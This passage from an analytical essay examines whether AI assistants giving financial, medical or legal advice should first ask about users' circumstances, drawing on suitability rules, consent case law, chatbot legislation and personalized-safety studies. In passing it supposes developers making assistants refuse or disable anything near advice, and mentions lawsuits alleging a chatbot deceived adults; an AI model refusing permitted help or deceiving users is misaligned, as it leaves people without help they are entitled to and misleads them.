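Suitability rules help only if advisers act on the answers they get, and the evidence on that is discouraging. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained auditors to American financial advisers, posing as clients. Some auditors presented portfolios that chased recent high returns, some held a lot of their employer's stock, and some had diversified, low-fee index funds. Advisers tended to encourage the return-chasing, which was in their own financial interest, and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees even on clients who already had good index funds. The advisers weren't missing information, so asking more questions would not have solved the problem. The visits predate Regulation Best Interest, so they don't show how American brokers behave under it.

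Foerster, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2017), in *Retail Financial Advice*, studied the portfolios of Canadian clients, whose advisers must record facts such as risk tolerance, time horizon and financial knowledge. Those facts, along with others such as age and income, explained only about 12% of the variation in the share of their money that clients held in risky assets. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to about 30%. An adviser's own portfolio also predicted clients' holdings well. Clients paid on average more than 2.7% a year for advice that largely reflected the adviser's personal taste.

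A low figure doesn't prove that the advice was bad, since many clients may need much the same portfolio, and an adviser may learn things in conversation that never reach the form. The adviser's influence is harder to explain away. If two people with the same circumstances hold different portfolios because they saw different advisers, the questionnaire had little effect on the advice. Whether an AI assistant gives personal advice is therefore better judged by whether its recommendations change with the user's answers than by how many questions it asks.

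Some of the trouble may lie in the questions, and risk tolerance is the hardest of the nine facts to measure. Still, people seem to know something about their own attitude to risk. *Individual Risk Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2011) analysed a large German survey that asked people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Among 450 adults who answered this question and also chose between a lottery and a safe payment for real money, the ratings predicted the choices. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) compared 39 measures of risk-taking in about 1,500 people. People's descriptions of themselves agreed fairly well with one another and were stable over time, while gambling-type tasks did worse on both counts.

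The risk questionnaires that firms use have a weak record. In 2011 the Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, examined 11 risk-profiling tools and found that nine had weaknesses that could produce flawed results. It also found that many advisers considered a client's attitude to risk but failed to take proper account of capacity for loss. Joachim Klement's *Investor Risk Profiling* (2015), a review for the CFA Institute Research Foundation, concluded that standard questionnaires typically explain less than 15% of the differences in how much investors hold in risky assets. Holdings are an imperfect yardstick, since many investors hold assets that don't suit them. UK firms must now make sure that these tools are fit for purpose, and must identify and mitigate their limitations. An assistant would probably do better to ask how the user would be affected if the investment lost a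 third of its value than to ask for a risk score and rely on it.

### Where general-purpose chatbots stand

Under Article 54, a firm that gives advice through an automated system keeps full responsibility for assessing suitability, so a bank whose chatbot recommends investments must gather the same facts as a bank with human advisers. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA regards general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT as outside its remit, but tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably be inside it, even if both use the same underlying model.

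The Mills Review, which Sheldon Mills led at the request of the FCA's board, is the fullest official examination of this gap. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) explains that the regulatory boundary depends on the activity, whatever kind of company carries it out. A company needs authorisation if it carries on a specified activity in relation to a specified product "by way of business". Regulated advice means a personal recommendation that takes account of individual circumstances.

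That description closely fits some chatbot conversations. Mills divides the use of AI into five levels, from a tool that a person operates to a system that acts while the person watches. He says the regulatory boundary first comes under real pressure at the middle level, where the AI recommends and the human decides. He writes that personalised recommendations at this level are likely to resemble regulated activity but may sit outside the rules. Fatchett (2026), a solicitor, goes further in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* He argues that the FCA's conclusion that chatbot users are not receiving regulated advice deserves serious scrutiny, though he acknowledges "genuine legal complications". One obvious complication is whether a company that sells a general assistant is in the business of giving investment advice just because some of its customers ask for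 it.

Mills left the question open and recommended that the FCA consider a short review of general-purpose models. The review would cover how people use them for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, what harm may result, and how the existing rules apply to a conversation. The FCA would then amend its guidance, recommend that the government change the regulatory boundary, or make no changes. Mills proposed completing this within three to six months of publication on 6 July, so by early January 2027.

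So far, the FCA has responded by asking for warnings. In a speech on 19 October, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, asked the providers of general-purpose AI for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers", EconoTimes reported. She set no deadline, and said the FCA was including six of Mills's seven recommendations in its current work. According to Professional Adviser (2026), she also thinks the boundary between regulated and unregulated AI advice is becoming blurred. Three days later, in *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026), the same publication reported that Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, had ruled out pressing for new legislation. Mills had said guidance could bring clarity without legislation, but had also recommended that the FCA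 consider seeking stronger powers from the government in the long term.

A disclaimer would address a real misunderstanding. In a survey of 5,026 consumers that the FCA commissioned in April 2026, only 40% correctly said they would have no formal recourse after investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool. The other 60% may include people who said they didn't know. An FCA survey in July covered 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who had or were considering investments. EconoTimes reports that 44% of "the younger respondents" wrongly believed regulation covers financial information from AI, but doesn't make clear whether this means the whole sample. Mills found that about 26% of people trust general-purpose tools for financial advice.

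American law leaves a similar gap for different reasons. *Regulation Best Interest* binds brokers, dealers and the people who work for them, so it doesn't cover a software company that is none of these. A separate law, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, covers those in the business of advising others about securities for pay. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the publisher of an investment newsletter fell outside that law, largely because he gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice. Advice from a chatbot that knows a user's debts and retirement date is hard to call impersonal. That alone doesn't make the chatbot's developer an investment adviser, and the Court decided *Lowe* long before software could discuss a person's finances with them.

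In the EU, the duty in MiFID II falls on investment firms. The European Securities and Markets Authority said in 2024 that firms using AI to serve retail investors are still bound by their existing duties. The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, classes assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk but doesn't class investment advice that way.

These boundaries may discourage AI companies from asking about users' circumstances, even though the duty exists to make advisers find out about their clients. The more an assistant learns about a user, the more its answer looks like a personal recommendation, and the stronger the argument that its developer needs authorisation. A developer that wants to stay outside the rules therefore has a reason to keep answers generic and not to ask. Account links complicate this, because a chatbot that can read a user's balances and debts has many of the facts a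 broker must gather, even if it never asked for them.

### Should the duty extend to chatbots?

One argument for extending the duty to chatbots is equal treatment. A user who hears "put the £20,000 in this fund" can lose the same £4,000 whether the advice came from a bank or a chatbot, but only the bank had to ask when the user would need the money. Regulated firms told Mills that the rules stop them from offering personalised help that chatbots already give. He also warns that commercial arrangements such as referral fees and paid placement could develop outside the regulatory boundary before anyone supervises them. The Mullainathan study shows what can happen when an adviser profits from a particular answer. A disclaimer doesn't remove that incentive or make the advice suit the user, and FINRA doesn't let brokers disclaim their suitability duties.

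However, most people who lost access to a chatbot's advice would not get a human adviser instead. Only about 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, and Mills says AI could help close this gap. A strict ban on recommending without the necessary facts is reasonable in an adviser's office, where the client has set aside an hour, but some people will leave a chatbot if it questions them first. The earlier worked example suggests that one good question is worth asking even if a modest share of users drop out, but nine questions might not be. A general-purpose assistant would also have to recognise when a chat about budgeting had turned into advice about a security, and a cautious developer might make it refuse anything close to such advice.

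Evidence from human advisers weakens the case for applying all the suitability rules to chatbots. Canadian advisers gathered facts about their clients but still gave many of them similar portfolios. However, the rules also make an identifiable firm answerable for the fit between the advice and the client, and that may do more good than any particular question on a client questionnaire. A developer who faced that liability would have a reason to check whether the model uses the answers.

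Mills points to another way to impose some of this. Under Britain's Designated Activities Regime, the Treasury can regulate a specific activity without requiring every company that carries it out to seek full authorisation. A narrow rule of that kind could borrow from targeted support by requiring an assistant, before it recommends a particular investment, to check for the few facts most likely to make it a disaster, such as expensive debt, an early need for the money or a suggestion from a stranger. Two or three questions would prevent much of the serious harm, and people could still get general information without answering any.

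The gap could also narrow if regulated firms were allowed to do more. Mills suggests that, as AI becomes more capable and makes fewer errors, the FCA might loosen the rules on targeted support so that these firms could use AI to give more individual help. The FCA has separately consulted on simpler forms of regulated advice. The ABI, the trade body for British insurers, supports the idea because more people are turning to unregulated AI tools, but it doubts that firms could offer such advice profitably under the current plans.

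## What must doctors and lawyers find out before they advise?

What doctors and lawyers must ask depends on the case, and much of it follows from their other duties. No regulator gives them a fixed list of facts to collect from everyone. A doctor must diagnose competently, which requires asking questions, and must tell patients about the risks that matter to them, which is hard without knowing what they care about.

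### Taking a history

When a patient complains of chest pain, a doctor asks when it started, what makes it worse, what illnesses the patient has had and which medicines they take. Taking this history is part of the ordinary standard of care. In British law, a doctor who diagnoses or treats someone must follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. The UK Supreme Court calls this the professional practice test in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). A judge can override that body's opinion only in the rare case that it doesn't stand up to logical analysis.

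The profession therefore largely decides which questions a competent doctor asks, and the patient's values have little influence on them. Whether someone who wants ibuprofen also takes a blood thinner, for example, is a medical question that matters whatever the patient hopes to get from treatment.

### A duty to tell that leads to a duty to ask

Informed consent is the rule that a doctor must tell a patient what matters to their choice before the patient agrees to treatment. The leading cases are about doctors who kept quiet. The rule only indirectly creates a duty to ask, because a doctor who knows nothing about a patient can't work out what would matter to them.

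In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), Judge Spottswood Robinson of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., dealt with a 19-year-old FBI clerk who had pain between his shoulder blades. A neurosurgeon, William Spence, operated on his spine without mentioning that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. When the patient's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence answered "not anymore than any other operation". The day after surgery the young man fell out of his hospital bed, and within hours he couldn't move his legs. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later. (The cause was in dispute, and the appeals court sent the case back for a jury to decide.)

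Spence testified that telling patients about the risk was bad practice, since it might frighten them out of surgery they needed. Most American courts at the time would have looked at what other doctors usually disclosed. Judge Robinson held instead that a risk is material if a reasonable person, in what the doctor "knows or should know to be the patient's position", would probably consider it significant. He considered making doctors disclose whatever the particular patient would find significant, but thought this would force them to second-guess people whose ideas they could hardly know. Asking the patient is the obvious remedy, but he said little about it beyond noting that doctors are well placed to learn a patient's background. American states have never agreed on the standard, and many still go by what doctors customarily disclose.

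British law went further in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to produce large babies with broad shoulders. Diabetic mothers had a 9–10% risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck during a vaginal birth. The risk of grave harm to the baby was far smaller, at about 0.2% for a serious nerve injury in the arm and less than 0.1% for brain damage or death. Montgomery's obstetrician didn't mention the risk of the shoulders getting stuck, and believed that most women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean. Montgomery's son got stuck for 12 minutes. He has cerebral palsy, which a caesarean would have prevented.

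Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The obstetrician said she never asked "specifically about exact risks" and would have got an answer if she had. The trial judge accepted this as a defence, reasoning that a patient who voices a worry has not asked a question. The Supreme Court reversed the decision. Lords Kerr and Reed thought it unreal to put the burden of asking on a patient who may not know there is anything to ask about.

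Kerr and Reed kept a version of the American test and added a second part. A risk is also material if the doctor "is or should reasonably be aware" that this particular patient would probably attach significance to it. They said that percentages alone can't determine whether a risk is material, because its importance depends on things like its effect on the patient's life and how much the patient wants the benefit of the treatment. A surgeon who knows that a patient plays the piano for a living may therefore have to mention a risk of slight stiffness in one finger, even though it wouldn't matter to most people. A surgeon who never asks about the patient's work may not realize that the risk matters, and then has to argue in court that there was no reason to know.

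The General Medical Council's *Decision making and consent* makes this implied duty explicit for British doctors. It says that they must seek to explore the needs, values and priorities that influence a patient's decisions. They should also ask which risks the patient would and wouldn't take to achieve a result, and should not rely on assumptions about what the patient considers important. The guidance adds that it would be unreasonable to go through every possible side effect, so doctors should let what matters to the patient guide what they cover. Asking therefore allows a doctor to give a shorter explanation. Without information about the user, an AI assistant has to give either a very long answer or one that may omit what the user needs.

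### The limit on what patients must hear

Neil McCulloch, aged 39, went into a Scottish hospital in 2012 with severe chest pains. A cardiologist who was asked to advise on his case visited him when he seemed much better. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), she asked whether he had any chest pain, and he said no. Because he was not in pain and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, she didn't think anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen were appropriate and didn't mention them. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after he went home.

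His family argued that she should have told him about the drugs, because whether an alternative is reasonable depends on the patient's own circumstances, objectives and values. The court disagreed and held that the professional practice test decides which alternatives are reasonable. In its example, a doctor who can think of ten treatments may rule out six if a responsible body of medical opinion supports this, and need only discuss the other four. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) points out that the doctor still can't mention only the one they prefer.

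This limit is sensible, since a patient who hears ten options may take in none of them. But it means the doctor shortens the list before the law requires any consideration of the patient's values. The family's lawyers objected that a patient might want one of the discarded treatments and would never learn that it existed. Ordinary history-taking also mattered, because the doctor's view of the drugs was based partly on one answer the patient gave about pain.

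### Misjudging what a patient wants

A doctor can diagnose a disease correctly but recommend the wrong treatment by misjudging what the patient wants. In *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012) call this a preference misdiagnosis. They illustrate it with Susan, a 78-year-old with breast cancer and heart failure, who dreads surgery but accepts her doctor's advice to have a mastectomy. Afterwards she meets a friend who chose hormone therapy because she expected to die of something else before the cancer troubled her, and Susan realises that she would have chosen the same. A second woman, Linda, has the same surgery because of a biopsy mix-up and turns out not to have cancer. Linda's hospital opens an inquiry at once, but nobody investigates Susan's case because nobody knows that anything went wrong.

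The evidence suggests but does not prove that such mistakes are common. Mulley and colleagues cite research in which doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients rated keeping the breast as a top priority, when only 7% did. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy rated living as long as possible as a top priority, when 59% did. In a British trial, 48% of women with abnormal menstrual bleeding had surgery under usual care, compared with 38% of those who received written information about the options and an interview about their preferences. Mulley and colleagues also cite large regional differences in treatment, but these are weaker evidence because supply and habit affect them too. Two of the three authors had financial ties to organisations that produce decision aids for patients.

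Susan didn't know that hormone therapy was an option, so asking her "What would you like?" at the start would not have helped. Mulley and colleagues therefore have the doctor begin by explaining that there is a choice, then describe the options and watch how the patient reacts, and only then ask whether the patient is ready to decide. People know some of their goals, like keeping a job or getting to a wedding in June, before they hear any options, but they often don't yet know how they would weigh one side effect against another. An assistant that asks about such trade-offs before it explains the options will get poor answers.

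They also want doctors to start with a guess about what the patient wants, based on data about similar patients, and to revise it during the conversation. An assistant that calculates the value of information would work much like this. If the patient asks for a recommendation, the doctor should give one or say that they need to know more first.

### Should an adviser try to change what someone wants?

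Emanuel and Emanuel, in *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), describe four views of how doctors should treat patients' values. The Council of Europe's *Theoretical framework of the doctor-patient relationship* calls the paper influential. The Emanuels illustrate the differences with an imagined patient, a 43-year-old woman whose breast cancer has not spread. She has recently divorced and gone back to work. Radiation after removal of the lump is well supported, but the evidence for chemotherapy in cases like hers was mixed at the time.

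| Model | What it assumes about the patient's values | Advice to this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | The doctor can tell what is best without much input | Have radiation and chemotherapy |
| Informative | The patient already knows them and lacks only facts | The figures for each option, with no recommendation |
| Interpretive | They are unclear or in conflict, and the doctor helps to work them out | Have radiation but skip chemotherapy, which would take months she needs for rebuilding her life |
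| Deliberative | They can change through discussion, and the doctor may argue for better ones | Have radiation and join a trial of chemotherapy, partly to help future patients |

A doctor who follows the informative model does not need to ask about the patient's values, since the patient will apply them privately. A doctor who follows the interpretive model has to ask a lot about them. A doctor who follows the deliberative model asks about them and then tries to persuade the patient.

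Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model. They argue that people are often unsure what they want and that autonomy includes examining one's own desires, which usually takes a conversation with someone else. Doctors already use this model when they urge smokers to quit. The objections are that doctors have no special knowledge of how important health should be relative to everything else in life, and that advice would vary with the doctor's values. A doctor using the interpretive model can also unwittingly attribute their own opinions to an exhausted patient who goes along with them.

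The deliberative model is harder to defend for a chatbot than for a doctor. The Emanuels defend it partly on the grounds that patients choose doctors partly for their values and can switch to another. But a handful of AI systems advise hundreds of millions of people, so if one of them favours aggressive treatment, or altruism, it does so with everyone it advises. The Emanuels think the informative model may suit a single meeting with no continuing relationship, such as a visit to a walk-in clinic, and many conversations with an assistant are like that. Yet the informative model fails the people who most need help, who have all the figures and still don't know what to do. The interpretive model probably suits them best, provided the assistant states its reading of what they want and lets them correct it.

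### Patients who would rather not discuss it

Kerr and Reed hold that a doctor has no duty to discuss risks with a patient who makes it clear that they would prefer not to. The General Medical Council is a little stricter. When a patient doesn't want to be involved in a decision, it tells doctors to find out why, since the patient may be frightened or overwhelmed, and to explain that some basic facts are necessary, including any risk of serious harm. If the patient refuses to hear even those, the doctor must judge whether the consent is valid. It is more likely to be valid if the treatment is well established and the patient clearly wants it.

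This is more flexible than the rule for British financial advisers, who must not recommend anything to a client who withholds necessary facts. But declining to hear about risks gives up a protection that exists for the person's own benefit, whereas declining to say which medicines they take may leave the doctor unable to prescribe safely. A user who tells an assistant "no questions, just tell me what to do" is usually refusing to supply facts, and may well be happy to hear a warning. The assistant can respect that by answering and naming the one circumstance in which the answer would be dangerous.

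### What lawyers must find out

Most states have adopted the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* in modified form. Rule 1.1 requires competence, which, according to the official comments, includes inquiring into the facts of the problem, with more care when more is at stake. Under Rule 1.2, the client decides the objectives, including whether to settle a case or plead guilty. A lawyer for a tenant facing eviction therefore has to learn whether the tenant wants to stay in the flat or leave with the deposit, since those goals call for different negotiations. Rule 1.4 requires the lawyer to explain enough for the client to make informed decisions, much as informed consent does in medicine.

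Rule 2.1 requires candid advice, even when the client won't like it. Under its comments, a lawyer may take an experienced client's request for purely technical advice at face value, but may have to tell an inexperienced client that more is involved. Lawyers ordinarily have no duty under the comments to investigate a client's affairs unprompted or to give advice the client doesn't want. An assistant could also distinguish between experienced and inexperienced users, since the way a user words a legal question often shows how much they know.

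Criminal law has a close parallel to *Montgomery*. Jose Padilla, a truck driver who had lived legally in the United States for some 40 years, pleaded guilty to transporting marijuana after his lawyer told him not to worry about his immigration status. The plea made his deportation almost certain. In *Padilla v. Kentucky* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that defence lawyers must tell non-citizen clients when a guilty plea carries a risk of deportation. A lawyer can't reliably do that without knowing which clients are citizens, so under the bar association's standards, defence lawyers should find out a client's immigration status and assure the client that the information matters for the defence. That assurance is worth copying, because a question about citizenship can sound like a threat.

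Lawyers can also limit the scope of their help under Rule 1.2, if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent. The comments give the example of a short phone call about a common, uncomplicated problem, which is acceptable unless the call is too short to produce advice the client can rely on. Hotlines and advice-only clinics work this way. The lawyer must still be competent, but competence is judged against the purpose of the call, so the lawyer doesn't need the caller's full history.

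People who are not lawyers can give legal information but not legal advice. A court clerk may tell a tenant how to file an answer to an eviction claim and when it is due, but may not tell her what to say in it. States define the practice of law differently, but applying the law to one person's facts usually counts as practicing law, and asking about those facts is a step towards doing so. In 1999 a federal court in Texas banned the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that interviewed users and adapted legal documents to their answers. The judge thought this went beyond publishing a book of forms. The Texas legislature quickly changed the law to permit such software if it carried a clear statement that it was not a substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court lifted the ban.

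### How legal experts would have a chatbot respond

Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But...*, held workshops with 20 legal experts about how a language model should respond to legal questions. They asked the experts what would make a response to realistic queries appropriate or not, rather than asking for general principles. The experts raised four groups of factors: who the user is and how they behave, what kind of question it is, what the AI can do, and the effects on society.

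The experts mostly preferred the model to help users find relevant information and work out the right questions to ask, rather than give definitive legal judgements. The assistant would tell the user which facts a lawyer would need, instead of asking for those facts itself. This suits a tenant who has an appointment at a legal clinic next week, but it is much less useful to one who has no prospect of seeing a lawyer and still doesn't know what those facts mean for their case. Lawyers also have an interest in keeping legal judgement for lawyers, and the models these experts had in mind were far weaker than those of 2026.

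They also raised the problem of confidentiality, which bears directly on asking. What a client tells a lawyer in order to get advice is normally privileged, so an opponent can't demand to see it. A user's messages to a chatbot generally lack that protection. A defence lawyer would naturally ask "Were you driving?", but an assistant that asks the same question may prompt the user to write down a confession that a prosecutor could later obtain. The assistant can often avoid this by giving a conditional answer or advising the user to save that detail for a lawyer.

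### Laws on chatbots that give medical or legal advice

American states have begun to regulate chatbots that do professionals' work, starting with therapy. Illinois and Nevada passed laws in 2025 against AI practising as a mental health professional, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) adds five more, including Colorado and Maine. Maine's law forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional delivers it (Hooper Lundy & Bookman, 2026). California's AB 489 is narrower and extends existing bans on misleading use of health care titles to companies that develop or deploy AI, according to National Law Review. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* counts 33 new state laws on AI in health care in 2026, across 22 states, seven of which set requirements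 for consumer chatbots.

These laws mostly govern what a chatbot may do or claim to be, whereas suitability rules let an adviser make a recommendation as long as the adviser has first asked about the client's circumstances.

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) would go much further, imposing liability for damage caused by a chatbot "impersonating certain licensed professionals". Its sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, argues in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026) that a person who poses as a doctor and gives harmful advice commits a crime, and that the same standard should apply to a chatbot that invents a medical licence.

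The New York bill covers much more than impersonation. Oliver Roberts, who teaches law at Washington University in St. Louis, explains in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) that it would reach any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it, even if the chatbot never claimed to have a licence. Users could sue for their losses, and a company could not avoid liability by telling them that they were talking to a machine. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* interprets the bill the same way. Companies that only license their technology to others would be exempt, so OpenAI would presumably be liable for ChatGPT but not for another firm's chatbot that runs on its models.

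Roberts expects companies to respond by disabling anything close to legal help, which would most hurt people who represent themselves in court. Like the rules on financial advice, the bill could discourage companies from letting chatbots ask about a user's circumstances. It has not become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records that it went to the Senate's Rules Committee on 5 June 2026.

### Which duties suit an assistant

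Doctors and lawyers can check facts and follow up in ways that most assistants can't. A doctor can press on an abdomen or order a blood test, which is how the man with bromide poisoning got his diagnosis after he reported taking nothing. A lawyer can telephone the landlord and check the court file. The General Medical Council expects doctors who are uncertain about a treatment to arrange in advance how they will monitor its effects and review the decision, whereas an assistant usually has to wait for the user to come back. Assistants can now read an uploaded lease or a connected medical record, but they still depend heavily on what the user chooses to type.

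Professionals also answer for their mistakes. A patient can sue a doctor for negligence, and a regulator can take away the doctor's licence. AI companies can be sued too. Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults. But a state's lawsuit over a product is very different from one user's claim that an assistant should have asked about her medicines.

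These differences count against copying the full medical history. A doctor's long list of questions makes sense partly because an examination and tests will follow. Without them, twenty questions about a headache could give the user the same false confidence as a long financial questionnaire. A few questions are still worthwhile, especially those whose answers would send the user to a doctor that day. The formal apparatus of consent doesn't carry over well either. A surgeon needs permission because the surgeon is about to cut somebody open, but a user who gets advice from a chatbot can ignore it. (An assistant that is about to file a claim or cancel an insurance policy on the user's behalf is closer to the surgeon's position.)

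The duty to learn what someone wants applies almost unchanged to an AI assistant. Doctors have to ask whether a patient would trade a year of life for fewer months in hospital, and lawyers have to ask whether a tenant wants to stay. An assistant can ask such questions too. It can also follow the duty in *Montgomery* to raise serious dangers that a person wouldn't know to ask about, and the rule that an adviser can't present only a favourite option, since neither requires a physical examination. Lawyers who offer limited help agree with the client what it will cover, and an assistant can adapt this practice by saying which facts its advice assumes.

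If an AI assistant had to either investigate like a lawyer or stay silent, many people would go without advice, in law as in finance. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Most of those people would have to rely on a search engine or a relative, and neither is required to ask about their circumstances.

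Professional standards exist because bad advice can be worse than none. People without a professional also have no one to catch a mistake. A non-citizen who pleads guilty on a chatbot's advice may have no lawyer to stop him. For such users, a legal hotline is a better model for an assistant than a full-service law firm. If a tenant calls about eviction papers, hotline staff will probably first ask when her hearing is, because she could lose the case by default if she misses it. An assistant can ask the same question and, in the same message, tell her not to miss the hearing.

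## Does advice improve when the assistant knows the user's circumstances?

In most experiments, an AI assistant gives better advice when it knows the user's circumstances, but the size of the improvement varies a lot. In one large test, two or three well-chosen facts brought most of the benefit. In another, the advice given to vulnerable users was still fairly risky even when the assistant had five facts about them. Assistants also sometimes ignore a relevant fact they have been given. Much of the evidence consists of scores that language models gave to written answers, and none of it measures whether users ended up healthier or richer.

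### The same answer for different people

In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues put 48 health and finance questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions drew on Reddit posts about subjects like debt and buying a home and gave no details about the person asking. People who reported professional experience in health care or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, with 14 facts about each. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and little social support. OpenAI's o3 model scored the safety of every answer from 1 to 7, both for a generic user and for particular clients.

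The answers were identical in both cases, so only the client's circumstances could change the score. o3 rated the answers at about 5 (safe) for a generic user, 5 or 6 for clients of low vulnerability, and 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients. For moderately vulnerable clients, financial answers scored the same as for a generic user, and health answers scored about a point lower. An assistant that never asks about circumstances may therefore serve many people well, but an average score would obscure the harm to highly vulnerable people.

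Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's scores against expert judgement. A model given details of someone's illnesses and debts may score an answer lower just because the person sounds fragile. The pattern was the same for all three assistants and both subjects, which the researchers take as some evidence that the scoring is reliable. But o3 did all the scoring, so any bias it has would affect all the results.

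Real conversations show a similar gap. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) covers 15,555 health conversations from the full ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the replies on the scale that Kempermann and colleagues had used. About one conversation in five scored 3 or less, which the researchers call high-risk.

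In 5,657 of these conversations, the user had revealed something relevant in an earlier chat. When Gemini scored the replies again with that information, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, depending on the country. In India, it rose from 29% to 44%. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe were scored as risky for the user the second time.

Fitness and lifestyle advice changed most. Its high-risk share rose by 26 to 30 percentage points when Gemini had information about the user, although this advice had seemed to be among the safest kinds. Fasting, for example, is harmless for most healthy adults but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. An assistant that asks about health only when the subject sounds medical, such as chest pain, will miss many at-risk users who ask about something like a diet plan.

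Better information about the user would not have fixed everything, because some of the bad advice would have been bad for anybody. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found incorrect or harmful advice, or advice without a needed warning, in 61 of them. The high-risk share, scored without any profile, rose with each main version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, then fell back with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, so newer models had not clearly solved the problem. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella can't fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of when people used it. Their participants were also paid crowdworkers, so the rates don't describe whole countries.

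### How much a few facts help

These scores show that generic answers suit some people badly, but not whether an assistant would answer better if it knew more. Kempermann and colleagues tested that separately by adding one, three or five facts about the client to each question, such as "I make about $35,000 a year". For highly vulnerable clients, the safety score rose from 3 to almost 4, roughly half the distance to the generic score of 5. For clients of medium vulnerability, the score barely rose.

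The researchers conclude that the facts users could realistically disclose are not enough to make the advice safe. That may be right, but the models never received all 14 facts. The remaining gap could come from the nine missing facts or from the models' failure to use the five they had, and each cause would need a different remedy. Some of the gap may also be impossible to close, because a person with no savings, poor health and nobody to turn to runs a higher risk with almost any decision, however good the advice.

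Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, found a much larger benefit. They built a test called PENGUIN, with 14,000 scenarios from seven areas of life, including health, money, work and relationships. Half came from Reddit posts and half from a language model. Each one pairs a question, such as whether to leave a partner of five years, with a profile of up to ten attributes:

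- age, gender, marital status, profession, economic situation and education
- physical health, mental health and any history of self-harm
- current emotion.

Six models answered each question with and without the profile. GPT-4o, which was always given the profile, scored the answers from 1 to 5. The average score rose from 2.79 without the profile to 4.00 with it, and every model improved. Wu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with those of human raters on 350 cases and found a correlation of 0.92, out of a maximum of 1.

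However, the score is the average of three ratings: risk, empathy, and how well the answer fits the user's situation. A model that has read the profile will almost certainly do better on fit, and it can score higher on empathy by acknowledging that the user is anxious. The 1.2-point rise is therefore good evidence that the answers became more personal, but weaker evidence that they became less dangerous. All the models except GPT-4o were also small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and far less capable than the models people use now.

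Some facts helped much more than others. When Wu and colleagues gave the models one attribute at a time, information about the user's emotion and mental health improved scores the most, probably because the test concentrates on distressing situations and rewards empathy. For the saver with £20,000, the most useful fact is when they will need the money, which isn't one of the ten attributes.

Wu and colleagues then gave the models only three attributes of each user and compared ways of choosing them in 50 scenarios. Always using emotion, mental health and self-harm history brought a moderate improvement. A random choice worked well for some users and not at all for others. The best results came from trying all 120 possible sets for each user and keeping the highest-scoring one. This method somewhat overstates the improvement, because the highest of 120 scores will partly be luck. The results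 still suggest that the best three questions differ from user to user, so a short standard questionnaire would include some questions of little use.

### A system that plans its questions

No assistant can try 120 sets of facts while a user waits. Wu and colleagues designed a system called RAISE that tries different sets of facts in advance, on practice questions, without changing the underlying model.

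RAISE searches for a good order in which to ask about the ten attributes. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play board games. The search starts with an assistant that knows nothing about the user, and each branch of the tree adds one fact. In every round, the search moves down the tree by choosing the attribute a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

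Q(a) is the average safety score so far when the assistant knows attribute a and the facts already on that branch. N(a) is how often the search has tried a, and N is the total number of tries across all the attributes still available. π(a) is a smaller model's estimate of how much a matters, and c sets how much the search explores. The formula favours attributes that have led to safe answers, but also promising ones that the search has rarely tried.

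When the search reaches a new set of facts, it adds more facts until it hits the limit on questions. It then has the model answer with those facts, scores the answer, and updates the averages along the whole branch. After many rounds, RAISE stores the best sequence of attributes with the practice question. The smaller model's guesses cut the computation to about a quarter.

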